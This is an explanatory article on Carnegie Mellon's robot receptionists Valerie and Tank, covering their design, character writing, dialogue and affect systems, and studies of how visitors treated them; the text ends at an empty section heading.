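# Valerie and Tank, the robot receptionists of Carnegie Mellon's Social Robots Project

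## What were Valerie and Tank, and why were they built?

Valerie and Tank were robot receptionists at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Valerie started work in the entrance of Newell-Simon Hall, home of the School of Computer Science, in November 2003, and Tank took over in October 2005. Reid Simmons, a research professor at the university's Robotics Institute, led the group that built them, and writers from the School of Drama gave each robot a personality and a life story. The group called such a robot a "roboceptionist".

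Visitors entering the building passed a wooden booth containing a drum-shaped machine with a monitor for a head. The 15-inch monitor displayed an animated face. Valerie's had short blonde hair and large blue eyes, above a blazer and a scarf. A laser scanner under the ledge of the booth tracked people by their legs, and a motorised mount could swing and tilt the monitor to turn the face towards whoever had walked up. Visitors typed questions on a keyboard, and a second screen showed what they typed. The robot answered aloud in a synthetic voice while the lips on the monitor moved in time.

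The robot could look up people's offices in the university's database, give directions around campus, and report the weather, date and time, according to *Believable Robot Characters* (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, 2011), an overview of the project. Staff and students could also swipe an identity card to identify themselves. The robot greeted Simmons with "Hi, boss" when he swiped his card in front of a VOA reporter (*Carnegie Mellon Institute's 'Roboceptionist' Interacts with Office Workers*, 2004).

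Tank had the same hardware as Valerie and most of the same software, with a new face, voice and biography. WGLT's *Robot Receptionist Dishes Directions and Attitude* (2005), a National Public Radio story, describes a blue face that reminded the reporter of Frankenstein, at a desk with desert camouflage and a framed photograph of Dwight Eisenhower. The character's full name was Marion "Tank" LeFleur, but Engadget's *Robotic butlers, bartenders and receptionists at Carnegie Mellon (video)* (2012) warned readers against calling it Marion. The robot was still greeting people from its kiosk that year.

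### A machine with a character

Valerie and Tank were social robots, meaning robots that interact with people through human social conventions such as greeting, gaze and conversation. More specifically, the group wanted them to be "believable characters", a term from animation and drama that Simmons and colleagues define using a 1994 article by Joseph Bates. A believable character gives an illusion of life strong enough for an audience to suspend disbelief, but it need not be honest or reliable. Their examples are the magic carpet in Disney's *Aladdin* and the teapot in *Beauty and the Beast*, neither of which anyone would mistake for a person. The group gave its robots cartoonish faces because more realistic ones might have led visitors to expect abilities the robots lacked.

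The team gave the robot a character largely to keep people from getting bored with it. People take extra interest in a new device and lose it as the device becomes familiar, which researchers call the novelty effect. A robot with few functions is especially prone to this in a lobby where the same people pass every morning. Simmons told VOA that the team had asked how to keep people from ignoring the robot after a week or two. They decided to give it a life story that continued between visits. Simmons compared the plan to television soap operas, which run for decades while characters and plots change, and told National Public Radio that changing stories would hold people's interest more than anything useful the robot did.

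The work needed playwrights, and Simmons came from a different kind of robotics. *Reid Simmons Wins Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence* (Steinberg, 2004) describes his earlier robots, including Xavier, which navigated the corridors of another campus building, and Nomad, which searched for meteorites in Antarctica. His partner was Anne Mundell, an associate professor of design in the School of Drama who was interested in computers for the theatre. She designed the booth and modelled the face. She told the student reporter Keppler, in *Carnegie Mellon welcomes the new robo-secretary to its campus*, that the first computer version of the face was "completely hideous".

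Under Mundell's supervision, four graduate students each wrote one strand of Valerie's life. One, Kevin Snipes, described the character to Lin as an underdog struggling in a world of humans (*Robot Receptionist Debuts*, Associated Press, February 2004). Another, Tara Meddaugh, similarly described her to Keppler as a robot that tries to fit into the human world and can't. The partners classed her differently, Mundell as performance art and Simmons as a social robot.

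### Vikia and GRACE

Simmons's group had already tried out faces and manners on two other robots. The Social Robots Project began with Vikia, a robot with an animated woman's face on a flat screen. Its makers gave it a personal history as the university's first robotic student. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Vikia* page calls it the first step towards making robots more acceptable to people, and says the later robots were based on its hardware and software.

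The group used Vikia to study what makes people willing to stop for a robot in a corridor. In *The Role of Expressiveness and Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*, Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons (2002) measured how two features each affected people's willingness to engage in a short interaction. The features were a humanlike face that could show expressions and the robot's ability to turn towards the person it was addressing. The researchers hypothesised that both were minimal requirements for effective social contact between a human and a robot.

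Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons wrote in an earlier version of the paper, which they presented in 2001, that some results were contrary to their expectations. In a 2012 column summing up the group's experiments, Simmons wrote that people engage more with robots that have expressive faces. He didn't make the same claim for robots that turn towards people, though Valerie had both features.

The second robot was GRACE, short for Graduate Robot Attending ConferencE, which replaced Vikia as the project's platform. Five institutions built it together. It was six feet tall and had a face on a flat screen. Its task came from a challenge at the 2002 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Edmonton, Canada. A robot had to start at the front door, take the lift down, find the registration desk, stand in line, register, go to the exhibition hall and give a talk about itself.

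GRACE attempted the challenge on July 31. About 200 people followed it, by Simmons's estimate in Carnegie Mellon News' *GRACE Successfully Completes Mobile Robot Challenge at Artificial Intelligence Conference*. It completed every stage, though with more help than some press coverage suggested. A large pink poster marked the registration desk, and a team member with a microphone headset had to repeat and correct spoken instructions because the speech recogniser worked poorly. The crowd pressed in so closely that the robot kept stopping after a few feet.

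When the robot tried to join the queue, a bug made it misjudge where the line ended, and it barged into the middle, bumping one of the judges. Simmons remembered his team watching in mortification while the audience loved it. Many people later told him it was the most "human" moment of the competition. The episode is funny but awkward for a project about manners, because the spectators warmed to the robot when it broke the rule its makers had taught it.

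Most of Valerie's software came from GRACE, according to the Associated Press' *Robot receptionist acts human*, a longer version of the wire story. GRACE had trouble with speech and crowds, but these caused Valerie little trouble. Visitors typed to Valerie because Simmons thought speech recognition was too hard in a noisy lobby. Valerie sat on a commercial mobile robot base from the same model family as GRACE's, but the base stayed in place, so Valerie didn't have to move through crowds.

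### Why a receptionist

Simmons and colleagues made the robot a receptionist because they wanted people to come across it often and be free to use or ignore it. The role also had to be familiar enough that nobody needed instructions, and people had to have an occasional real need for it. A receptionist meets these conditions because everyone knows roughly what to ask one, and people who are lost in a university building need directions. The job also suits a machine with limited abilities, since the robot stays in one place and the booth's counter separates the public from the equipment.

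Another, simpler reason for the choice, Simmons told Keppler, was that he wanted a robot anyone could walk up to. The Robotics Institute had plenty of robots, but they were usually out of visitors' reach. In the university's announcement, Carnegie Mellon Today's *Meet Valerie, Carnegie Mellon's First Storytelling Roboceptionist*, he added that the group had wanted a robot in the building for nearly ten years. Some members of the public took the job title literally and e-mailed to ask how the university could add to unemployment. Simmons answered that the robot had not taken anyone's job.

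The lobby also gave researchers a place to study how people deal with robots. Most such studies take place in laboratories, where the experimenter decides who takes part, what they do and for how long. Simmons and colleagues chose to work "in the wild", their phrase for a setting in which people approach the robot if and when they choose. They argue that people behave more naturally there. Part of their evidence is that the logs contain foul language, personal questions and marriage proposals, which people are less likely to produce when they know that someone is recording them. The recording was not secret, since the booth displayed a research notice, but no experimenter stood by. A lobby also brings in people who seldom volunteer for studies, such as support staff and visiting parents with children.

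A laboratory session also ends within the hour, while everything about the robot is still new. That is a particular weakness for this project because the group was interested in what *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (Gockley et al., 2005) calls long-term human-robot "relationships", and a permanent installation is about the only place to look for those.

In this setting, the researchers usually could not tell who was typing, how old they were or what they wanted, and stopping people for a questionnaire would have spoiled the impression that the robot was running by itself. So they had to infer users' intentions from the transcripts, and they needed hundreds or thousands of interactions, over weeks or months, to distinguish an effect from noise. This limits the project's findings, but the group probably could not have avoided it without giving up the setting.

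### The case for human manners

In his 2012 column, Simmons gives two reasons why robots should behave socially, even though nobody expects a car or a microwave to do so. The first is that robots will probably be the most complex technology people ever deal with, and learning a new way of interacting with them would be a burden. People already know the rules for dealing with other people, so if a robot follows those rules, its behaviour is predictable and they have nothing new to learn. The second is that people seem to want to treat robots as social beings. Many of them typed "hello" and "goodbye" to Valerie, and thanked the robot for its answers.

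Mundell had said something close to the first reply in 2004, when she told Keppler that both departments wanted a machine that had learned to interact with people, rather than people having to learn to interact with a machine. That reply is plausible as a forecast about household or hospital robots, but it is weaker for Valerie, because a plain search box would have found the same offices and most visitors already knew how to use one. The second reply rests on what people actually did, although a robot that greets passers-by first partly invites the greeting it gets back.

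Human norms are also harder to follow than they look. Simmons gives the example of a lift, where children learn to let everyone get off before they get on. In practice, people wait only for those who intend to get off at that floor, which they judge from glances and posture without noticing that they do it. A robot that follows the simple rule will sometimes wait for someone who is staying on.

People judge such failures more harshly when the software has a face. *Robots get friendly*, a February 2004 article in the Christian Science Monitor, reported on studies of how people react when software fails. People assume they typed the wrong thing when a search engine returns nothing useful, but they think a humanlike face is stupid if it answers with a non sequitur. Simmons admitted to the newspaper that Valerie failed easily in such exchanges. When asked the way to Sesame Street, the robot searched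 its database and reported that it could find no such place. A faculty member swore at the robot and told Simmons that it had failed the test because it did not react appropriately. The group fixed that, but visitors kept coming up with new swear words.

When the university presented Valerie to the press, Simmons openly told Lin that the robot did not understand its surroundings as people do, and that the project was "creating illusions that this robot is really more socially aware than it is". That is very nearly the definition of a believable character. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond to computers, defended the approach in the longer Associated Press version. He said that people expect technology to follow human rules, and that it loses credibility the minute it breaks one. His point explains why the illusion was worth building and why one mistake could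 spoil it.

Simmons and colleagues argue for this approach in jobs where rapport is part of the work, such as reception. They do not claim that every robot should follow it, and note that in some stressful and demanding tasks even human teams skip pleasantries and use stripped-down language.

### From Valerie to Tank, and since

The robotics and drama departments had been collaborating for two and a half years by the time of the public announcement in February 2004, so they began around the summer of 2001, before GRACE went to Edmonton. Valerie had been in the booth since November 2003, but the first months seem to have been a trial, since The Christian Science Monitor still described the robot in February as about to go on duty. The university told the press that it considered Valerie the world's first robot receptionist with a personality. Its own newsletter made a more limited claim, calling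 Valerie "one of the world's first storytelling roboceptionists".

Tank replaced Valerie in October 2005. In 2008 a third roboceptionist, Hala, began operating in the main atrium of Carnegie Mellon's campus in Doha, Qatar, at a counter beside human receptionists and security staff. Visitors type questions in Arabic or English, and Hala answers in the same language. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute says Hala was built on the same foundations as Tank, with money from the Qatar National Research Fund. Majd Sakr and Brett Browning ran the work in Doha with Simmons in Pittsburgh.

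What has happened to Tank since is less clear. A 2024 copy of the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Roboceptionist* page has the notice "This Project is no longer active" and lists Marion LaFleur, a slightly different spelling of Tank's own name, among past staff. The notice probably referred to the research and not the robot, because the institute invited the public to meet Tank in the entry area of Newell-Simon Hall on April 12, 2024, and did so again for April 4, 2025, in the programme of its *2025 National Robotics Week Robotics Institute Open House*. That 2025 event is the latest firm date for Tank. A copy of the project page from April 2026 lacks the notice and describes Tank in the present tense, but the wording is old and may simply not have been revised. No known source gives a date when Tank stopped working, or explains what became of the robot if it did.

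## How did the robots play a character and hold a conversation?

Before a visitor reached the keyboard, Valerie or Tank had to pick out people who might want to talk from everyone else crossing the lobby. The software compared laser readings with a model of the empty lobby, grouped neighbouring readings that differed from it into one object, and tracked that object. It then sorted people into the four classes that Michalowski, Sabanovic and Simmons set out in *A Spatial Model of Engagement for a Social Robot* (2006). People standing far from the robot were "present", those idling closer to it were "attending", those standing next to the booth and watching were "engaged", and those taking part in an exchange were "interacting".

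The class determined what the robot did. The robot turned towards attending people. It greeted engaged people aloud and then nodded at them occasionally, and it prompted interacting people if they weren't typing. Michalowski and colleagues point out that a robot built only to have as many conversations as possible could reasonably address everyone who passed, but a receptionist who did that would be a nuisance.

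For almost two years the robot relied on the laser alone. The group then added a camera to detect faces. If it found one turned towards the robot, the software moved that person up a class. Over two weeks this cut the number of people the robot greeted inappropriately by 69%, but correct predictions of who would go on to type rose only from 19% to 25%. The camera also helped when the laser lost track of someone mid-conversation, which had made the robot treat the same visitor as a new arrival.

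To see what was still going wrong, the researchers filmed the booth for about twelve and a half hours over two days and coded the video frame by frame. The robot had registered 1,500 people entering the engaged zone, but the video showed people standing there only 174 times. Most of the rest were walking through. The robot turned towards people 816 times. Two thirds of those turns were towards passers-by, and about half of the turns towards passers-by came at least three seconds after the person had gone past. More than half of the robot's greetings got no response. The greetings mildly upset some people, who felt bad about not stopping to answer.

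People approached, typed or otherwise responded after 48% of the remarks the robot addressed to them, but after only 26% of the times it turned. Michalowski and colleagues concluded that the robot should turn early and often and save speech for people who were clearly starting an interaction. That is sensible advice about politeness, but the percentages are weak evidence that speaking works better than turning, because the robot tended to speak to people who were already near the booth, and some of them would have stopped anyway.

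The researchers also noticed from the video that they could often guess from a person's first movements who would end up at the keyboard. This suggested using speed and direction as well as position. Simmons and colleagues describe a later classifier that learned from several weeks of laser data to predict how likely a person was to stop, given their position and velocity. The software kept updating this prediction as people moved, and the robot greeted a person once the likelihood passed a set threshold. If someone stopped at the keyboard without typing, the robot gave them brief instructions. If they kept ignoring the robot, it said that it was ignoring them too.

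### From the keyboard to the voice

Typing avoided the problem of speech recognition in a noisy lobby. It also gave the researchers a definite sign that someone was talking to the robot, which they used to check whether the robot had greeted the right people. However, only one person could type at a time. In the filmed sessions, 46% of interactions involved a group, whose members often took turns at the keyboard, and it was unclear how the robot should behave towards those who weren't typing.

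The typed text went to AINE, an open-source chatbot that the group had adapted. AINE lets developers write rules that each match certain patterns of words. Some rules give a scripted reply, while others start a procedure. When someone asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the program requests a report from a free web service, extracts the forecast and puts it into a sentence. It looks up offices in the same way, using the university's online directory.

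Rules suited a lobby better than a grammatical parser, which would have tried to work out the structure of the whole sentence. People at a public keyboard type fragments and slang that may have little structure, but a template can pick out "weather" from almost any of them. Rules also let the robot deliver the playwrights' lines exactly as written. However, someone has to anticipate each way of asking a question, and the robot can't answer even a simple one that matches no template. The booth therefore had a plaque listing topics that worked. Keppler reported that when a visitor used an unfamiliar word, Valerie replied that it didn't know the word.

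Commercial speech software turned the program's chosen reply into sound and supplied the sequence of speech sounds that set the shape of the lips. The face was adapted from SimpleFace, an AT&T program. The head made small movements within the screen, and the whole monitor turned for larger ones. The robot glanced down at the keyboard while someone typed, blinked at irregular intervals, and flared its nostrils as if breathing. When nobody was there, it acted out phone calls. According to Carnegie Mellon Today, passers-by could overhear Valerie talking to friends, business callers and a parent called the "motherboard".

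### Writing a year of someone's life

For each character, people from the School of Drama proposed several candidates at a meeting, and the two departments chose one they thought would be interesting and acceptable in a university building. The drama team then wrote the backstory, a fixed history that visitors discover bit by bit, including the character's age, family, living situation and past jobs. They also modelled the face, and Simmons's students built the moving muscles underneath it. Mundell told Carnegie Mellon Today that people in the two fields create things in much the same way and differ only in the languages they use.

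Besides a backstory, each character had storylines, which were series of events that unfolded on set dates. A character usually had three or four of them running through an academic year, each building to a climax and a resolution. Some ended after a few months, and others replaced them. The writers had to supply lines for before and after each event. If the robot had a date on Saturday, it might start talking nervously about it three days earlier, and by Monday it would have different lines about how badly the evening had gone. Simmons and colleagues report that the writers typically wrote the whole year's dialogue at once, though in Valerie's first months the writers were still planning to add chapters for people who came back every week or so.

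Valerie's four story threads covered therapy, work, social life and her hope of becoming a lounge singer. Each had ten episodes, according to Diverse Education's *Robot Debuts as Receptionist at Carnegie Mellon* (2005). Valerie was in her mid-twenties, admired Barbra Streisand, and had dated a vacuum cleaner, a water cooler and a Chevy Impala. A human child ran away from her in tears, but she cheered up after winning a nightclub talent contest, her first competition against humans. Much of the comedy came from her singing. Her voice had very limited pitch, but she was confident in it and, as Snipes told Lin, had "no idea she's awful."

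Tank was a more bitter character. He had failed as a satellite robot at NASA, then failed again at the CIA, and he complained that both agencies had hired him only to fill a quota. When National Public Radio asked what he thought of Simmons, Tank replied that he didn't know his boss very well yet and wondered about the man's shifty eyes and his hair. Tank could also talk about Pittsburgh and its American football team, the Steelers. One of the project's storylines was about the difficulties of being a robot without arms, and another was about a robot who believed that the supervisor was out to get it. The second sounds very much like Tank, although Simmons and colleagues don't say which robot either storyline belonged to.

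Both characters' backstories give visitors a reason for what the hardware can't do, such as that the robot sings badly, has no arms or can't hold down a better job. Meddaugh told Keppler that the writers all tended towards black humour, but making the characters flawed was also practical, because a glamorous or highly competent character would have been harder to believe in after the first wrong answer.

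Accounts by the drama team are scarce beyond these interviews. The theatre scholar Michael Chemers was the founding director of the university's degree in production dramaturgy. His profile at LMDA, an association of literary managers and dramaturgs, mentions work on the dramaturgy of social robots, but it is unclear whether that work included Valerie or Tank.

### "Who is your boyfriend?"

Because the story changed from week to week, the group kept it in a database and had the robot's answering rules look up details there. If a rule had contained the name of Valerie's boyfriend, someone would have had to rewrite it, and every other line that mentioned him, after every break-up.

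The database contains objects, such as characters, buildings and pets, and each object has attributes, such as a name, an age or a job. Each attribute is a timeline divided into intervals, each with its own piece of dialogue. In an example from Simmons and colleagues, Valerie's "boyfriend" attribute might have one value from November 2003 to December 11, a second until March 15, 2004, and a third until the "end of time". When a visitor types "who is your boyfriend", the program looks up the "boyfriend" attribute of the "Valerie" object, finds the interval that includes the current date and time, and has the robot speak the line stored there with any facial expression attached to it.

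If the three values were the vacuum cleaner, the water cooler and the Chevy Impala, in that order, the answer to the same question would change over time without anyone editing the software. A visitor would hear about the vacuum cleaner on December 1, the water cooler in January and the car in April.

The program could also search the timeline for a different date, so it could answer "who was your boyfriend last January". To answer a question such as "what is your pet's name", it first found the robot's current pet and then that animal's name. The database also stored facts that never changed, such as the robot's name, as attributes with a single interval, so they worked in the same way as facts that did change, such as who the robot was dating.

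The timelines followed the calendar, regardless of what a particular visitor had heard. Someone who went away for a month could miss the climax of a storyline and would have to ask about it afterwards. The group wanted the robot to remember people who swiped an identity card, so that it could wish them a happy birthday and avoid repeating stories to them. The robot treated everyone else as a new visitor each time.

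### Emotions, moods and attitudes

The robots also had a model of affect, meaning emotion and mood, that changed how they delivered their lines. Rachel Kirby, who had published earlier work on the project as Rachel Gockley, developed the model with Jodi Forlizzi and Simmons. *Modeling Affect in Socially Interactive Robots* (2006), their paper on it, distinguishes immediate emotional responses from the robot's overall mood and its long-term attitudes towards individual visitors.

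The robots could express joy, sadness, anger and disgust, with disgust serving as frustration when a robot failed to understand something. Developers tagged pieces of dialogue with an emotion, which the face showed for the length of the line, at any strength from slight to full. The expressions came from a code devised by François Delsarte, a nineteenth-century acting teacher who linked outward gestures to inner states. In a web-based study, people could recognise the expressions fairly easily.

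The robot's words and face did not always match. If a visitor typed "I love you", the robot was supposed to look happy while objecting that the visitor didn't even know it. When Simmons tried this on Tank for National Public Radio, the reporter heard an even, unimpressed reply, perhaps because a flat synthetic voice can easily hide the effect of a smile.

Mood lasted longer and came mainly from the storyline. Each event contributed a positive or negative mood that grew exponentially as the date approached, peaked when the event took place, and then faded exponentially. If several events were close together, the program added up their contributions. A simple way of writing this is

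M(t) = Σ Aᵢ · 2^(−|t − tᵢ| / h)

where M(t) is the mood on day t, Aᵢ is the strength of event i at its peak (negative for a bad event), tᵢ is the day of the event, and h is the number of days in which its effect halves. This formula and the numbers below are illustrative and follow the verbal description by Simmons and colleagues. Suppose Tank's brother gets married on Saturday, with a strength of +8, and Tank has a row with his supervisor on Monday, with a strength of −4. Each effect halves with every day's distance from the event.

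| Day | Wedding | Row | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | +4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Saturday | +8 | −1 | +7 |
| Sunday | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Monday | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Tank's mood then strengthened emotions of the same sign and weakened those of the opposite sign, in proportion to the mood's intensity. If each point of mood changes an emotion by 5%, a compliment that would normally produce happiness of strength 10 produces 13.5 on Saturday and 9 on Monday. An insult that would normally produce anger of strength 10 produces 6.5 on Saturday and 11 on Monday.

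The gradual rise before an event suits a wedding, which a character can look forward to. It suits bad news less well. Unless the developers handled surprises separately, Tank would start sulking about an argument before he had any reason to expect it.

Visitors could also affect the robot's mood. Kind remarks improved it only if it was already positive, while hostile remarks lowered any mood. Both effects faded until the mood returned to the level set by the storyline. In 2005, Simmons told National Public Radio that it would be interesting to see whether people felt sorry for Tank and tried to cheer Tank up. Taken literally, the rule the group later described means that visitors might have got a brief smile from a sad Tank but could not have improved its mood. The group later ran an experiment on how the robot's mood affected visitors.

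Attitudes were the third part of the model. *Robot Emotions*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides that covers the project, gives one definition of an attitude as the accumulated emotions experienced with a particular person, reflecting the relationship over time. Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2010), in *Affective Social Robots*, still presented attitudes as a way to develop long-term relationships between people and robots. But a robot has to recognise a person to apply an attitude to them. In late 2005 Tank could detect a person's presence but couldn't tell by sight whether they had met before, and Simmons hoped to add face recognition. Until then the identity card was the obvious way to link an attitude to a person, which left out most casual visitors.

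### The reply that spoiled Valerie

The default response, a stock reply that the robot gave when no rule matched, was a weak point in all this writing and modelling. One of Valerie's began "Look, I can give you directions", then offered a song or the weather, and ended "if you want anything else, I can't help you."

The line is quite useful as a list of functions, but it is a rude thing for a receptionist to say to a stranger. Simmons and colleagues wanted Valerie to be naive and slightly neurotic but very pleasant, and they found that visitors took the reply as snide or even hostile. Valerie failed to understand about a quarter of what people typed, so visitors saw the reply often and it came to dominate their impression of her. A visitor might never ask about the therapist or the talent contest, but almost anyone who typed a few questions would get the default reply.

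At least one of the writers seems to have had a sharper character in mind than the one the roboticists later described, so the default response may have exaggerated a trait that was already there. Snipes had told Lin that Valerie got testy after a while on the job, and she told visitors who walked up but didn't type that she would be getting back to work. Keppler called the robot snippy and its voice almost icy.

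For Tank, the group made sure that all such phrases reflected his character. His failures were probably also easier to write. NASA and the CIA had both let him go, so being unable to answer a question fit his backstory, and a grumpy reply sounded like him.

### With a language model

Language models can answer questions in wording that no rule anticipated, so a receptionist built on one needs a stock reply far less often. But they still need to be given local information. *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head Employed* (2026) describes Kim, a robot head that used ChatGPT and sat on the front desks of public offices in 2025. Someone had to give it the relevant laws for a building authority, and the opening hours and book locations for a city library. Language models can also be slow to reply and can make things up, which template rules rarely did. The guidance robot in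 *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026) fills the pause with a non-committal opener of fewer than ten characters, too short to contain a false statement. Designers also still have to work out what will hold people's interest. Smit (2026), in *LLM-based Social Robot for Pleasant Supervised Visit in Security Waiting Rooms*, found in the laboratory that storytelling improved people's mood less than more interactive activities did, and replaced it with an animal guessing game for the field trial. But Smit measured mood just before and after a session, while Simmons's group hoped a story would bring the same people back for months.

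## How did visitors treat the robots over the years?

Most visits to Valerie were short. In their 2005 paper on the robot's first nine months, Gockley and colleagues counted over 16,000 interactions, about 88 a day, and the median length settled at just under 30 seconds. That was long enough to ask for an office and hear where it was, but too short to hear one of Valerie's monologues, which ran for two to three minutes. People listened to the monologues for about 12 seconds, a tenth of the story at most.

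Gockley and colleagues' main lesson was that the robot should take turns with visitors when telling its stories, keeping each piece short enough for them to respond to. Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi's *Receptionist or Information Kiosk* (2010) includes a conversation that illustrates this. A visitor asked whether Tank had a girlfriend. Tank described a date with Heinzilla, the scoreboard at Pittsburgh's football stadium, and added that he could never see her again. The visitor typed "Why not", and Tank explained that he had rented a video of great moments at the stadium and found out how many people had scored with her, to which the visitor responded with sympathy.

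Smit's Delft thesis, from March 2026, weakly supports the same lesson. Nine people spent ten minutes with a robot that told stories, and eight spent ten minutes with one that answered questions and kept time. On a five-point scale from sad to happy, the storyteller's group fell by an average of 0.22 and the other group rose by 0.50, but chance could easily produce that difference (p = .27). The storyteller also tended to keep talking when interrupted. Smit then replaced the stories with a guessing game, and 89% of visitors in a real waiting room, apparently eight of nine, said the robot had improved their visit. The game ran on a different robot in a different place, so nobody has compared it directly with the stories.

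Of the 753 people who swiped an identity card when visiting Valerie, 233 (31%) did so again on a later visit, and these returning visitors stayed longer. This rate covers only people who were curious enough to swipe a card, and it misses anyone who swiped once and just typed on later visits. There is almost no comparable data for Tank, because visitors swiped a card in only 2% to 3% of the interactions that Lee and colleagues studied.

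Visitors were fairly patient with Valerie's failures. She gave a default response to 28.1% of what people typed, and 74.9% of those who got one then typed something else. Some were presumably rephrasing the question, but others may have been swearing at her.

### What people asked Tank

Tank's visitors were about as interested in the robot as in where things were. Simmons and colleagues report the topics of 197 interactions from five weekdays in March 2008. Two people coded the topics by hand, and an interaction could have more than one.

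| Topic | Share of interactions |
|---|---|
| The robot itself | 31.0% |
| Location of a person or place | 30.5% |
| Greeting or farewell only | 20.8% |
| Weather | 11.2% |
| Gibberish | 9.1% |
| Insults | 4.0% |
| The visitor | 3.6% |
| Date and time | 2.5% |
| Other | 2.5% |

Visitors asked for practical information (directions, the weather or the time) in 42.7% of interactions. They asked for such information and also asked about the robot in only 6.6% of interactions. Simmons and colleagues take this small overlap as a sign of at least two classes of users, those who needed practical information and those who were curious about the robot.

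The overlap is small. If the two interests had been independent, about 13% of interactions would have included both. But most conversations were too short to cover two subjects of any kind, and only 12.7% did. The figures are also for visits rather than people, so someone who asked for a room on Monday and about Tank's love life on Tuesday would appear as two visitors, one of each kind.

### Saying hello

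Many people greeted Tank before asking for anything. Lee and colleagues logged 1,180 interactions in March and April 2008, and 49.5% of them opened with a greeting. The period appears in their paper once as five and a half months and elsewhere as five and a half weeks. "Months" must be a slip, because at the reported 43 interactions a day, 1,180 take about 27 days, or five and a half working weeks.

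Lee and colleagues expected the first line to predict the rest of the conversation because people follow what psychologists call scripts, standard sequences of behaviour for familiar situations. The script for a human receptionist has a greeting, perhaps some small talk, a question, an answer and a goodbye. With an information kiosk, people give an instruction, wait for the result and correct it if necessary. Tank could prompt either script because it had a face and a name but also a keyboard and a mechanical voice.

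| | Greeted the robot | Did not greet |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 78.4 seconds | 31.4 seconds |
| Made small talk | 22% | 3% |
| Thanked the robot | 16% | 7% |
| Said goodbye | 21% | 11% |
| Asked about the robot | 48% | 38% |
| Asked for practical information | 50% | 52% |
| Asked intrusive questions | 5% | 10% |

The percentages in the table leave out 125 people who said hello and left, and 110 who typed only insults or nonsense. Among the rest, greeters and non-greeters were equally likely to want practical information, so the greeters had not just come for a chat. Most of the other differences fit the two scripts. People who skipped the greeting more often typed keywords without a verb (30% against 23%), as they might at a kiosk. But greeters used the imperative more often (17% against 10%), the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had predicted.

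The difference in conversation length is less certain than the difference in politeness. *Relating Initial Turns of Human-robot Dialogues to Discourse* (Makatchev, Lee and Simmons, 2009) analysed 1,676 dialogues with the same robot from the same two months, using software trained on 196 hand-labelled ones. Greeters were again more polite, thanking the robot for 25% of answered questions, compared with 8% for other visitors. More of them also carried on after the robot failed to understand (77% against 67%). But the two groups' conversations lasted almost the same time, 43.6 seconds for greeters and 45.4 for the others. One likely reason is that Makatchev and colleagues discarded dialogues of more than 20 turns, which would have removed some of the longest chats. They also divided the logs into dialogues automatically, and their share of greeters was lower, at around 40%.

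Lee and colleagues conclude that about half of the visitors treated the robot as a person and half as a machine. The logs support this reasonably well as a description of behaviour, but they can't show what visitors believed the robot to be. A polite person may say hello to anything with a face. Someone late for a meeting will skip the hello and the thank-you, whatever they think of the robot, and someone trying out a chatbot may type "hi" because it is the easiest thing to try. Lee and colleagues suggest that greeters might be lonely or just sociable. They checked a week of video from 2009 for simpler explanations, but gender, apparent age and number of companions did not predict who would greet the robot.

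Some visitors may also have been returning the robot's greeting. Lee and colleagues describe Tank as passive and say visitors always started the conversation, but Makatchev and colleagues found that some dialogues from the same months began within ten seconds of the robot greeting a passer-by. Visitors in those dialogues were slightly more likely to say hello, at 42% against 37%.

None of this undermines Lee and colleagues' practical proposal that a robot should chat with people who greet it and be brief with people who don't. A greeting can be a useful signal of how someone wants to talk even if it reflects their mood that morning rather than their idea of robots.

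### Insults, tests and audiences

Students sometimes cursed at Tank, according to National Public Radio, and the robot answered insults or banging on its keyboard with an angry line about wasting its time. The hand-coded sample from March 2008 had insults in 4.0% of interactions, while Makatchev and colleagues' software found rude language in about 2%. The software may well have missed some. Makatchev and colleagues report that it labelled at least 89% of cases correctly, but rudeness was so rare that a program that never flagged any would be correct more often.

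Lee and colleagues report that greeters and non-greeters insulted the robot about equally often (3% and 4%), but only after excluding the 110 people who typed nothing but insults or nonsense. All 110 were non-greeters, making up 18.5% of everyone who didn't greet the robot. Many may only have been hitting random keys, since gibberish was more than twice as common as insults in the hand-coded sample, but the non-greeters were clearly the rougher group.

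Some people were uneasy about Tank without being rude to it. In the student newspaper article *Artificial intelligence gets acquainted with human social standards*, Simkin reports that people unsettled by its constant watching called it the "Creeperbot".

Visitors sometimes tested the robots by asking questions to which they already knew the answer. Linguists call these display questions, and they were harder to spot than other behaviour. In one log, a visitor typed a person's name, got an office number, and told the robot that the person was not there. In *Do You Really Want to Know?*, Makatchev and Simmons (2010) tried to measure how common such questions were without interviewing visitors. They made Tank pretend at random that it couldn't find an answer, and then ask whether the visitor knew it. One visitor who had asked for Hamburg Hall, another campus building, typed out the route, starting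 with the double doors behind the robot.

Over three months, visitors asked a display question, one they already knew the answer to, in at least 16.7% of the interactions in which Tank asked them for the answer. This is a minimum because some people who knew the answer would not have bothered to type it, and because Tank might have asked about a different question from the one that was a test. The figure is also rough, since its standard error of 4.6 percentage points implies a sample of only about 66 interactions and a 95% range of roughly 8% to 26%. The sample leans towards people who stayed to play with the robot, because longer conversations were more likely to include Tank's request.

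Display questions affect how to read the topic table above, because the logs don't show whether a visitor who asked for directions was lost. If a large share of the people who asked for an office already knew where it was, the robot was less of a receptionist and more of an attraction than the 30.5% suggests.

Visitors sometimes asked the robot questions to show it off to someone else. Sabanovic, Michalowski and Simmons, in *Robots in the Wild* (2006), saw this in two days of video that the group also used to check the robot's greetings. Of 120 interactions, 29% involved two people and 17% involved three or more. Some visitors demonstrated the robot to friends, and others explained it to a tour group. Parents stood their children in front of the screen and typed for them. Visitors pointed out parts of the robot to each other 96 times.

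Many more people looked at the robot than used it. Sabanovic and colleagues counted 1,923 looks, 27.7% of which led to direct interaction. For the robot GRACE at a conference in 2005, the figure was 82%. They suggest that novelty explains part of the gap, because the receptionist had been in the same spot since 2003. But GRACE could also move and approached people to ask for help finding a team member in a pink hat, while most people in the receptionist's lobby were on their way somewhere else.

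### Tank and Hala

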